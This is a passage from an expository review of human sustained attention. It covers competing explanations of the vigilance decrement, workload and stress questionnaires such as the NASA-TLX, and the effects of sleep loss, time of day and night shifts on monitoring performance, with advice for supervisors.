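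Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that watchers keep deciding whether to attend to the display. Looking takes some effort because watchers must point their head and eyes at the display and focus. But *The vigilance decrement* points out that performance also declines when people listen or feel for signals, so the decision must also cover shifts of attention without visible movement. This idea can explain why people miss obvious signals, but not why they would look less often as the watch goes on.

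In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a reason why attention moves away from the task. They assume that the mind wanders by default and that keeping it on a task takes executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and direct attention towards it. Control weakens during the watch, so daydreams take a growing share of attention. The total amount of attention stays the same, but a watcher might give the display 90 percent of it at first and 70 percent half an hour later. Guidetti and colleagues list six tenets of the account, one of which is that daydreaming does no harm when a task needs only part of a person's attention.

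The account is less clear about why control weakens. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people settle into easier ways of working as they adjust to how rare the signals are, but Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

The opportunity-cost model, which Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013, treats the decline as a change in what people find worthwhile. A person watching a display gives up whatever they could have gained from the best alternative use of their attention. Daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding, as *Feeling the force* explains. If the reward for watching is fixed, watching becomes less worthwhile over time and people reduce their effort. According to *When do we experience effort?*, Kurzban and colleagues regard the feeling of effort as a person's conscious measure of what they give up by continuing. In this model, feeling tired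 does not mean that anything has run low.

### How the predictions differ

| Account | What changes during a watch | Effect of stakes that stay high throughout | What should accompany the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Capacity shrinks | Better detection overall, but an equal or steeper decline | Recovery only after rest |
| Resource control | Control over attention weakens | A smaller decline, if people choose to keep control up | More mind-wandering and worse scores on other tests of control |
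| Opportunity cost | Watching becomes less worthwhile than the alternatives | Little or no decline | Falling motivation, and quick recovery when the stakes rise |

A steeper decline on harder tasks doesn't distinguish between these accounts, because a harder task also leaves less room to daydream while doing it, which raises its opportunity cost. Experiments are therefore more informative when they change people's reasons for watching but keep the task and rest periods the same.

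### Scores between blocks

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports such an experiment with 595 students. For nine minutes, the students watched for zeros among Ds and backward Ds, with a new character flashing up about once a second. One character in six was a zero. The task had five blocks, with a ten-second pause after each. During the pause, 302 students saw a score for the block they had just finished (their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate), while 293 saw only a countdown.

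Sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.17 per block without scores and 0.03 with them. The effect sizes, which compare the fall with how much it varied between people, were d = −1.43 and d = −0.19.

Part of this difference came from an improvement after the first score. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell in both groups, but less with scores (effect sizes of −0.27 with scores and −0.50 without, on a different scale from the figures above). Scores also reduced but did not eliminate the decline in a second, 18-minute experiment with 99 students. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations with scores and 1.09 without.

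Robison and colleagues argue that depletion cannot produce this pattern. Both groups did the same task with the same pauses, and seeing a score does not restore capacity. Seeing their scores might lead people to try harder, which would raise their performance throughout. But the extra effort should use up their capacity at least as fast, so their performance should fall at least as steeply.

A defender of depletion can reply that people rarely use all the capacity they have. Suppose a watcher starts with 100 units of capacity and gives 60 percent, or 60 units, to the task. If capacity later falls to 80 units, a watcher who still gives 60 percent contributes only 48, but one who was disappointed by their latest score might raise the share to 75 percent and contribute 60 again. Performance would then hold steady. Once capacity fell below 60 units, more effort couldn't prevent a decline, so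 a longer or harder watch should bring the decline back. The decline that remained in the 18-minute experiment fits this reply but doesn't prove it. Robison and colleagues suggest testing the idea with tasks that differ in difficulty.

They also consider whether scores help people learn to do the task with less capacity. They think this is unlikely within 10 to 20 minutes for such a difficult judgement, though it remains possible because people improved after the first score.

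Their third experiment further weakens the case against depletion. Seeing their scores had no effect on 281 students at Notre Dame, a highly selective American university. Sensitivity declined either way, and motivation fell equally in every group. These students had done much better on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment, and a combined analysis suggested that scores mainly helped people with lower reasoning ability. However, Robison and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and the laboratories also differed. Their rule for removing extreme results also excluded 26 people from one of the three groups but only two from each of the others.

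They suggest that people who reason well may already keep track of their own performance, so they learn little from a score. If so, these students got worse even though they knew how they were doing.

### Money at stake

Paying people for each correct response raises their performance but does not necessarily change how fast it declines. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes two explanations that fit this result. Capacity might be running out, or people might be losing interest because less and less money remains to be won.

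To tell these explanations apart, they put $18 at risk in two ways. People watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds and pressed a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. In one version, each wrong press cost 25 cents, so after eight of the ten minutes only about $3.60 was still at stake. In the other, pressing for one mountain, marked with a green border, would cost the whole $18. People thought this mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes the researchers analysed.

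Among 18 people who did the small-loss version first, d′ fell by 0.08 a minute. When they then did the large-loss version, d′ fell by 0.01 a minute, which was not reliably different from zero. The type of loss accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in these rates of decline (η² = 0.24). This supports the opportunity-cost model, because the reason to keep watching stayed as strong throughout.

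But the order of the tasks mattered. Seventeen other people did the large-loss version first, and their d′ fell by 0.105 a minute. Practice alone does not explain the difference, since the same people still declined by 0.07 a minute when they then did the small-loss version. In another experiment, 18 people did the large-loss version twice and showed no reliable decline either time. The two groups' first attempts at the large-loss version gave conflicting results, which shows how uncertain findings from such small groups are. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may still use up some capacity, so their results count against depletion only as the sole cause.

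Offering a reward late in a session tests the accounts more directly, because it gives people a reason to try without letting them rest. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance recovered when a reward became available after two hours. The pupils' response to each event, a sign of arousal, recovered too. Reteig and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which an unexpected reward after an hour restored only part of the loss. Full recovery is hard to reconcile with exhausted capacity, but partial recovery could mean that some capacity was exhausted or that the reward was too small.

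### Control and mind-wandering

If weakening control causes the decline, control and detection should fall together. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, looked for this pattern in data from 617 people who took the ANTI-Vea, the half-hour attention test. They measured control by how strongly arrows pointing the wrong way interfered with responses to the central arrow.

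Interference grew during the session, and hits fell more steeply in people whose control declined. But the link was weak, explaining about 1 percent of the variation in the fall in hits (ηp² = 0.01), and the correlation between the two rates of change was only −0.14. Hits also fell in the third of the sample whose control held steady or improved, although under this account those people should have been protected from the decline. Reactions slowed more among people whose control had not declined, the reverse of the pattern for hits.

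The measure of how much control changed was unreliable, which would make any real link look weaker than it is. Even so, Luna and colleagues conclude that other causes must contribute.

Mind-wandering is more closely related to performance. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, interrupted 310 students 15 times during a ten-minute SART, the test in which people press for every digit except 3, to have them rate how far their attention was from the task. Accuracy fell and attention drifted as the session went on, and students whose attention drifted more tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48).

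That correlation does not show which came first. Someone running low on capacity might start daydreaming because the task had become too hard. Students who reported more motivation daydreamed less. If motivation protected accuracy by preventing daydreams, their accuracy should also have declined less, but it did not reliably do so. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, however, instructions meant to motivate people reduced both the growth in their use of other media and the decline in their performance.

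Mind-wandering can also increase without any overall decline in performance. In *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026) gave a SART of about 45 minutes to 18 younger adults (average age 23) and 16 older adults (average age 67). Fatigue and mind-wandering rose in both groups, but errors did not become more common. The younger adults pressed faster and wrongly responded to 24 percent of the digits they should have let pass, compared with 8 percent for the older adults, a difference in strategy that was present from the start.

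For a final block, Hanzal and colleagues offered some participants a chance to win £50. Only those without the offer slowed down, and the offer had no effect on accuracy. The digits came only every three to four seconds and people could rest between blocks, so the task may have left enough spare attention for harmless daydreaming. The study therefore shows that tired or distracted people do not necessarily perform worse at monitoring, but it provides less evidence about what causes a decline when one occurs.

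### Jumping spiders

Jumping spiders also respond less and less as a session goes on. *Vigilance all the way down* reports two experiments that first established this decline in the laboratory and then tested whether the spiders' sense organs had stopped responding to a repeated stimulus. Two changes meant to reverse such an effect made no difference, so the cause probably lies deeper in the nervous system. Humphrey, Glass and colleagues (2024) note that caffeine reduces the decline in spiders. A stimulant had a similar effect on Mackworth's watchers.

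Nobody has shown that spiders daydream, so if their decline has the same cause as ours, daydreaming cannot be essential to it. Daydreaming may still be one way in which human attention drifts. The opportunity-cost model can explain the spider's decline without daydreaming, because a spider that keeps turning towards an image that never becomes food wastes time it could spend on something else. But the spider may just be learning to ignore something useless, whereas a human watcher knows that the signal matters, so the two declines may have different causes even though their curves are similar.

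### Several causes at once

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude from a collection of recent studies that control, motivation, mind-wandering and capacity limits all contribute to the decline. The mixed results support this conclusion, but an account that allows any mixture of causes can explain any result unless it specifies how much each one contributes. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) similarly criticises depletion theory as qualitative and vague.

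Even a very simple model makes the disagreement easier to test:

$$E(t) = a(t)\,R(t)$$

Here $E$ is the attention that reaches the display after $t$ minutes, $R$ is the capacity available, and $a$ is the share of it that the watcher gives to the task. In a pure depletion account, $R$ falls while $a$ stays constant, and the reverse is true in the resource-control and opportunity-cost accounts. Detection depends on the product $aR$, so a falling hit rate could come from a drop in either one.

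A surprise bonus can help separate depletion from a shift of attention, because it should push $a$, the share of attention given to the task, close to its maximum. Suppose hits normally fall from 85 to 70 percent during a watch. One group is offered a bonus at the start and scores 90 percent, while another is offered the same bonus near the end and scores 84. Depletion then likely explains at most the 6 points lost despite the bonus, and at least 9 of the usual 15 come from people giving the task a smaller share of their attention. This split is approximate, because hit rates may not rise in proportion to attention and a bonus may also raise arousal.

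### What to look for on a real watch

The most useful sign that attention has moved elsewhere is that detection recovers without rest. Late in the session, a supervisor can tell the watcher that the next ten minutes are especially important, then compare hits on test signals before and after the announcement. Mackworth's telephone call worked much like this. If a believable request or bonus doesn't improve detection but a break does, exhausted capacity becomes a more likely cause. The announcement is also an interruption, so on some watches the supervisor should give a neutral message instead, for comparison.

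When a watcher misses obvious signals, a camera can show whether they looked away from the display, but not whether their mind wandered. To check for mind-wandering, the supervisor can occasionally ask what the watcher was thinking about just before the question. If reports of off-task thoughts become more common and cluster around misses, mind-wandering is probably involved.

Increasing phone use, or a drop in hits after the watcher has secured a bonus, points to opportunity cost. Reports of effort can refer to how hard the watch feels or how hard the watcher is trying. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* notes that people often find a task more effortful as time passes, but sometimes report putting less effort into it. A supervisor should therefore ask about the two separately.

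## Measuring the workload and stress of the watch

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that monitoring is demanding even when almost nothing happens on the screen. Psychologists had long regarded it as tedious but undemanding, and blamed the vigilance decrement on too little stimulation, which lowered arousal. In the studies the paper reviewed, people rated the workload of monitoring as high and finished less engaged and more distressed, especially after harder tasks. Warm and his colleagues combined these ratings with measurements of blood flow in the brain to defend the resource depletion account.

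### What watchers report

The National Academies chapter describes a 1977 experiment in which Thackray and colleagues had people watch a simulated radar for an hour. Afterwards, participants felt less attentive and more bored, strained, irritated and tired. In another study, ratings of fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues found in 1971 that stress hormones can also rise during a three-hour watch for slightly brighter lights.

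An hour of almost any dull work might worsen someone's mood, so a worse mood after a watch doesn't show that monitoring is especially taxing. A 1989 experiment by Warm's group is more informative because everyone worked the same hours. They alternated between one-hour watches and data entry for three 12-hour days in a row. They became more drowsy, strained and tired over each day and over the three days, and had more physical complaints. The changes were largest when the watch required them to remember a standard and the data entry was heavy.

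Soldiers react in much the same way as students. Johnson and McMenemy (1989) put soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty, standing as if in a foxhole and firing a simulated rifle at pop-up silhouettes. The soldiers detected the silhouettes more slowly as time passed, and their main mood changed from vigour to fatigue. Some of that fatigue may have come from standing for three hours.

### The NASA Task Load Index

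Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. The watcher rates the task on six scales from 0 to 100, usually straight after finishing. In the original version, the watcher also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the watcher picked it. The overall score is

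$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on a scale and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose a baggage screener gives these answers after a long session:

| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was the task? | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 50 | 2 | 100 |
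| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 75 | 5 | 375 |

The last column adds up to 1,005, so the screener's workload is 67. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which is quicker and, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, has become much more common. The same ratings then give only 52.5, mainly because physical demand counts as much as frustration. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

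In the vigilance studies that the National Academies chapter reviews, overall workload scores were near the upper end of the scale and generally higher than those for mental arithmetic, memory search or judging grammatical statements. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to the scores.

It is harder to tell how much of a high score comes from monitoring itself and how much from doing it for so long. Grier and colleagues found much higher workload among simulated factory inspectors than among students who sorted playing cards by suit, but the inspectors worked for 50 minutes and the card sorters for four. The comparison showed that the questionnaire could detect a difference, as Grier's group intended, but sorting cards for 50 minutes might also have been frustrating.

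### The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire

The TLX asks about the task, while the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire asks about the watcher's state of mind. People fill it in before and after a watch, so researchers can measure the change. Its ten scales form three factors:

- Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration.
- Distress combines tension, unpleasant mood and a lack of confidence and control.
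- Worry covers self-preoccupation, self-esteem and distracting thoughts, whether about one's performance or about something unrelated.

A shorter version has 21 items, which people answer on four-point scales. *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* gives "I was determined to succeed" as an item for engagement, "I felt tense" for distress, and "I reflected about myself" for worry.

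After a typical watch, people are less engaged and more distressed. In a 2014 experiment by Matthews and colleagues, people spent an hour looking for changes to symbols on a map, and their distress rose by nearly one standard deviation. Worry changes less predictably. Grier's inspectors became more anxious about their performance, but their overall worry was about average.

Some researchers treat engagement as a sign of available mental capacity. This is doubtful because the engagement factor includes motivation. A watcher with plenty of capacity who no longer cares about the task would also score low, as the opportunity-cost model predicts.

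### Harder watches and higher ratings

Several features that make signals harder to detect also raise workload. Gluckman and colleagues found in 1988 that workload was higher when signals were fainter. Galinsky and colleagues confirmed this in 1989 and found that a faster stream of events also raised workload. These results make the workload ratings more credible, since they show that people's ratings rise as the task gets harder.

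Even so, a change that improves detection may not reduce the watcher's workload or stress. In a 1991 experiment by Warm and colleagues, people given brief whiffs of peppermint or a floral scent during a watch detected more signals than people given plain air, but rated the task just as demanding and stressful. A watcher can also keep detection up by working harder, as the absent-minded people in Grubb's experiment seem to have done. A supervisor who looked only at their hits would not notice the extra strain.

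Detection can also fall when workload is low. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. Their tasks included counting symbols on images and checking whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. The software's recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for one group and 87 percent for the other.

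Average workload was only about 36, well below the middle of the scale. This was a plain average of six scales, so low physical demand can make the workload of a desk job look lower than it is. But even if everyone had rated physical demand at zero, the other five scales would have averaged only about 43. Distress did not rise, although engagement fell sharply (d = 1.31).

Accuracy on the tank task still declined. In the group with less reliable software, it was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and then recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on a map how close the drones were to the end of their routes, so they may have made a final effort.

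Wohleber's group suggests that even a light workload can slowly use up capacity, and that extra motivation made up for the shortage at the end. That could be true, but it weakens the argument from workload ratings. If high ratings are evidence of depletion and low ratings are compatible with it, the ratings can't show whether depletion occurred.

### Does effort mean that a resource has run low?

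Ratings of demand alone don't show that monitoring depletes a limited capacity, though they are used to argue that it does. People find monitoring demanding, and more so when signals are faint or events come quickly. But these ratings describe how hard the task was, whereas depletion means that the watcher had less capacity at the end than at the start. A task such as a crossword can be hard throughout without reducing a person's ability to do it.

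A single workload rating at the end of a watch can't show how workload changed during it. The rating may also reflect the last few minutes more than the rest, particularly if the watch ended badly. Researchers could instead stop separate groups after 10, 30 and 50 minutes and compare their ratings, so that nobody has to pause to give a rating and then resume the watch. Higher ratings from the groups stopped later would show that the task felt harder over time, but not why.

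The TLX also doesn't specify which mental resources a task needs, as *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX* points out. It doesn't measure fatigue either, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a person is exhausted. Its developers tried a fatigue scale but dropped it because people's fatigue had little to do with how they rated workload. Most of the tasks they used were not designed to tire people, so workload and fatigue may still be related in a long watch.

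Another problem is that the overall score can depend heavily on frustration. If the screener in the example had rated frustration at 15 instead of 75 and left every other answer the same, the overall score would have dropped from 67 to 47. Hart attributes the high workload of seemingly undemanding vigilance tasks to boredom. None of the six scales measures boredom directly, so a bored watcher may report it as frustration or as the effort of staying on task.

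Defenders of depletion can reasonably reply that boredom alone doesn't explain why workload rises with the event rate, since a faster display gives people more to do. This reply is less convincing for faint signals, because it is frustrating to keep wondering whether one has missed something. If harder signals raise scores on the mental demand scale but leave those on the frustration scale unchanged, boredom and annoyance become poor explanations.

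The conditions of the experiment may also cause some of the stress. Hancock's complaint that experimenters force people to watch applies to mood at least as well as to detection. Grier's students, who took part to meet a course requirement, had to hand over their wristwatches and phones and sit in a small soundproof chamber, knowing only that the task would take no more than 90 minutes. Waiting there with nothing to do might have been distressing too, and a group that only waited would have shown how much stress the watch itself added. The drone operators could tell when their task was nearing its end and had several kinds of work, and their distress didn't rise. But their task differed in too many other ways to show that control or variety was the reason.

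Real watchers often have little choice either. A guard can't leave a post just because it is dull. If lack of control causes much of the distress, the laboratory results may apply quite well to a guard who never knows when relief will come, but less well to a mammogram reader who can stop at any time. In that case, the remedy is to give the watcher more control, and the stress is weak evidence about mental capacity.

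The best reply is that the case for depletion never rested on ratings alone, because Warm and his co-authors treat blood flow in the brain as independent evidence. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how well blood flow tracks capacity.

### Using the ratings at work

A supervisor can use the TLX to compare two versions of the same job, such as a watch before and after a change of display. The six separate ratings are usually more useful than the total. High temporal demand suggests that events come too fast, while high frustration with low mental demand suggests boredom or a badly run post. A direct question about boredom is worth adding, with the answers reported separately.

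No particular TLX score means that a job is too demanding. Hart considered a general "redline" a long way off, because people rate a task relative to others they have experienced. A 60 given just after a frantic shift may mean something different from a 60 given after a quiet one.

The way people fill in the form can affect the score. When the index's developers compared formats, people gave ratings about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in the form's layout and in how researchers round answers may bias results. A supervisor should therefore keep the form and the scoring method the same throughout.

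*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether it makes sense to combine the six ratings. Averaging them assumes that a step from 20 to 30 equals a step from 70 to 80, and that a point on one scale equals a point on another. Nobody has established either assumption, which is another reason to look at the separate scales first.

Neither questionnaire can replace test signals, because how people feel may not reflect how much they are missing. Distress at the end of a watch is also hard to interpret. In the drone experiment, the more distressed students did worse on the tank task when the software was unreliable, but they reported their distress after the session, so doing badly could have caused it.

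### Health and turnover

There is much less evidence about what years of monitoring do to people. In one laboratory study, muscle tension rose during an hour-long watch, and people prone to tension headaches developed them. Drone operators commonly say that long missions leave them tired and struggling to pay attention. Both findings suggest that monitoring strains people, but the longest experiment described here lasted three days, so these experiments can't show whether the strain eventually causes illness.

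Wohleber's group suggests that people who find such work especially distressing or tiring may be more likely to leave. This is plausible, but the researchers did not follow anyone into a job. They also found that more neurotic and less conscientious students reported more distress, so a personality test might help identify people who would dislike the work. However, personality did not predict performance.

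An employer can learn more from its own records of sick leave and resignations. The fairest comparison is between staff who monitor and staff with similar hours and pay who don't, since night work alone could account for much of the difference. Exit interviews should ask about boredom and lack of control as well as tiredness, because people who leave because they are bored or lack control may not describe the job as stressful.

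## Setting hours: fatigue, sleep loss and time of day

A guard who misses an intruder at 04:00 may have been watching the screen too long, may have been awake too long, or may be working when the body is set for sleep. These causes add up, but each requires a different change to the rota. Shorter watches, for example, help with the first cause but don't make up for lost sleep.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

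Sleep researchers explain alertness with a two-process model. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the circadian rhythm, the body clock's roughly 24-hour cycle, which promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and most weakly in the early morning.

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe how the two combine. During the day, the clock's push rises along with sleep pressure and offsets it, so a rested person stays about equally alert from morning to evening. At night the push fades while sleep pressure keeps growing, and anyone who stays up gets sleepy quickly. As a first approximation,

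$$\text{impairment} \approx \text{sleep pressure} - \text{clock's push to stay awake}$$

*Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) showed that the effects of time awake and time of day do not simply add together. How much working at 04:00 impairs a watcher depends on whether they have been up for 2 hours or 26. In the study, nine people lived in a laboratory for three weeks on a cycle of about 33 hours awake and 10 hours in bed. Their body clocks kept to a cycle of about 24 hours, so each waking period began at a different point in it, and the researchers could separate the effects of hours awake from those of time of day.

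Reactions were slowest at the point in the body's daily cycle that normally falls between about 03:00 and 07:00, and fastest at the point that normally falls between about 15:00 and 19:00. The point in this cycle made little difference soon after waking but a very large difference after a long time awake. The early morning hours are therefore most dangerous for someone who has been awake since the previous morning.

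### The psychomotor vigilance task

Cohen's group measured reactions with the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), the standard test in sleep research. The person watches an empty box on a screen. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds after the last response, a running millisecond counter appears in the box, and the person presses a button to stop it. The test lasts 10 minutes. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse, and a press before the counter appears, or within 100 milliseconds of it, counts as a false start. Basner and Dinges (2011) recommend these specifications because laboratories had been running the test in different ways.

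The PVT suits sleep research because people can take it every two hours for days without getting better at it. Van Dongen and Dinges show how practice can hide the effect of sleep loss on other tests. People who spent only 4 hours a night in bed for two weeks stayed at the same level on a test of adding and subtracting, while rested people improved steadily with practice. Without the rested group, the researchers would have concluded that short nights did no harm.

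The test also measures the ability that sleep loss damages most. A 2010 meta-analysis by Lim and Dinges combined 147 tests from 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = −0.125), which was not reliably different from zero. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reviews such meta-analyses and notes that sustained attention suffered far more. In that paper's own experiment, repeated short nights also harmed attention more than working memory. So a watcher who talks sensibly at 04:00 may still be missing things on the screen.

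The PVT is a poor model of most monitoring work, however, because the counter appears about nine times a minute and every appearance is a signal. The results therefore show only how often a tired person fails to react promptly to something obvious, not whether tired people become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them.

### Short nights

In the best-known experiment on short nights, published in 2003, Van Dongen's group assigned 35 healthy adults to spend 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed every night for two weeks, and kept another 13 awake for three nights. Lapses stayed rare in the 8-hour group, who slept for about 7 hours. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, lapses kept increasing until the end of the two weeks, with no sign that people were adapting.

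By then, the 4-hour group lapsed almost as often as the sleepless group did in the daytime, according to Van Dongen and Dinges. The 6-hour group had reached the level of people who had missed one night's sleep, rather than the two nights commonly claimed (Soon, *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, 2026).

The participants' ratings of their sleepiness rose after the first short nights and then changed little, even as their lapses multiplied, and the ratings did not differ clearly between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* reports that people on a modest sleep deficit often did not feel particularly drowsy. Supervisors therefore cannot rely on watchers to judge their own fitness for duty, even when the watchers answer honestly.

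One long sleep can further hide the effects of earlier sleep loss. In the third week of Cohen's experiment, people tested two hours after waking had a median reaction time of 291 milliseconds, not reliably different from that of a better-rested comparison group. But their reactions then slowed by 65 milliseconds for every hour awake, compared with 24 in the first week. After 30 hours awake, the median reached about two seconds, though one or two people who were close to sleep may account for much of that figure. Basner and Dinges warn that such cases easily distort average reaction times, and recommend counting lapses or averaging response speeds instead. The evidence for the steeper decline is stronger, because Cohen's group also found it on several other measures.

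A watcher who has slept badly all week and then slept in on Sunday may do well on Monday morning and still be a poor choice for Monday night. Nobody has established how much sleep clears a sleep debt. Two nights of 8 hours in bed did not quite clear it for Van Dongen's participants. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people had one recovery night of up to 10 hours after five nights of 4 hours. Longer recovery sleep made them better at staying awake, but their attention did not improve correspondingly.

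### Flickering attention

Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges, in *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation*, proposed that sleepy people drift within seconds between a normal state and one that is neither properly awake nor asleep, rather than simply slowing down. In their account, the urge to sleep repeatedly overcomes the effort to stay awake. This "state instability", as they called it, would explain why a sleepy person can answer one prompt in a quarter of a second and the next in three seconds.

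Reaction times mostly fit the idea that sleep loss causes intermittent lapses. In Cohen's experiment, sleep loss produced many more slow responses but left the fastest ones largely unchanged. In people kept awake for 88 hours, however, even the fastest tenth of responses slowed, so some general slowing also occurs. False starts become more common too, perhaps because people try to make up for their lapses by pressing early. A supervisor can learn almost nothing from a quick check on a sleepy watcher, because someone who answers the radio at once may not be processing the display a minute later.

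If attention comes and goes in this way, sleepy people's performance should also decline faster within a session, because staying awake gets harder the longer a dull task goes on. As a baseline, *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had not been deprived of sleep slowed by 1.29 milliseconds per minute on the PVT, or about 13 milliseconds over the whole test.

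Basner and Dinges state that sleep-deprived people deteriorate faster than rested people during a 10-minute test. They tested 31 people in both states and show the gap in lapses widening over the 10 minutes. But they counted lapses cumulatively, so the gap would widen even if sleep-deprived people lapsed at a constant rate. Van Dongen and Dinges make a more telling comparison, in which sleep-deprived people who took a 20-minute version of the test had far more than twice as many lapses as those who took the 10-minute version. Van Dongen and Dinges attribute the difference to the length of the test, but the comparison is weakened because different people took the two versions.

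Low arousal alone may not explain why sleepy people's performance declines during a task. Hopkins and colleagues used ultrasound on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to lower people's arousal. Responses were about 9 milliseconds slower than after a sham treatment, but they were slower from the start, and performance did not decline any faster. The ultrasound had a much milder effect than a night without sleep, so a steeper decline might still appear at lower levels of arousal.

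### Night shifts

Night work combines a long time awake with the low point of the body clock, and it often leaves people short of sleep. Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, tested 20 technicians who monitor patients in a sleep laboratory. After a 12-hour night shift, their average reaction time was 13 percent longer and they had 425 percent more lapses. A rise from 2 lapses to 10 or 11 would be an increase of that size, so the starting number may have been small. The study had no day shift for comparison, so some of the change may come from working for 12 hours rather than from working at night.

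The first night shift is probably the hardest. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* reports a visual search experiment in which people on night shifts responded more slowly and lapsed more often. Their sensitivity (d′) fell most on the first night, though only when the search was difficult.

Results from baggage screening are more mixed. In *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task* (2008), 24 volunteers with no screening experience searched simulated X-ray images for weapons every two hours through a night without sleep and the following day. During the night they raised more false alarms and their accuracy fell, and the next day they also found fewer weapons. Time on task changed their speed and their willingness to report a weapon, but did not reduce their accuracy.

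*Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, examined 1,437 working screeners at a European airport. Screeners detected about 95 percent of the test images, with no reliable difference between night, early morning and ordinary morning shifts. False alarms averaged 14 percent of bags. Compared with ordinary mornings, the rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early morning shifts. Only the time screeners took per bag followed the daily rhythm seen in laboratories.

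Riz à Porta and colleagues' conclusion that night shifts are not a security risk goes further than their data. The "night" shifts started between midnight and 03:00, and the researchers assumed that screeners had got up about two hours earlier. If so, the screeners were working at a bad hour but had not been awake for long, and Cohen's group found that the body clock matters least under those conditions. They also screened for only about 20 minutes at a time and had some say in their hours. The results are reassuring about a well-organised night shift, but they don't apply to a guard who starts at 22:00 after a full day awake.

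Both screening studies found more false alarms at night, whereas people usually raise fewer as a watch goes on. If hits and false alarms fall together, time on task is therefore the more likely cause, but if false alarms rise while hits fall or stay the same, the watcher may be short of sleep. Two studies of one kind of work are weak evidence for a general rule, so the second pattern gives a supervisor reason to ask about sleep but does not establish that sleep loss is the cause.

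People are groggy and slow just after they wake, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Van Dongen and Dinges report that it is strongest at night and in people who are already short of sleep. Reactions are particularly poor for about the first 15 minutes. A relief operator who has just woken, even from a nap, should have time to become fully alert before taking over the display.

### Differences between people

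Some people consistently cope with a sleepless night far better than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) called these differences "trait-like" in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*. They kept 19 adults awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart. One person hardly lapsed either time, apart from a small dip in performance in the early morning, while another did badly both times. Stable differences between people accounted for 67.5 percent of the variation in the PVT data. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* reports a similar figure of 58 percent for lapses.

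The participants had spent 12 hours a night in bed for a week beforehand, so the vulnerable ones were not just short of sleep when they arrived. When the researchers repeated the test after a week of six-hour nights, the shorter sleep had less effect than the differences between individuals.

Nobody has found a good way to identify in advance who will cope well with sleep loss. Performance during the first 12 hours awake explained less than a quarter of the differences between people that appeared later. People who held up well on the PVT did not necessarily hold up on memory tests. A supervisor therefore has to check how each watcher does on test signals over several nights and offer day posts to those who keep doing badly.

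### Too much to do or too little

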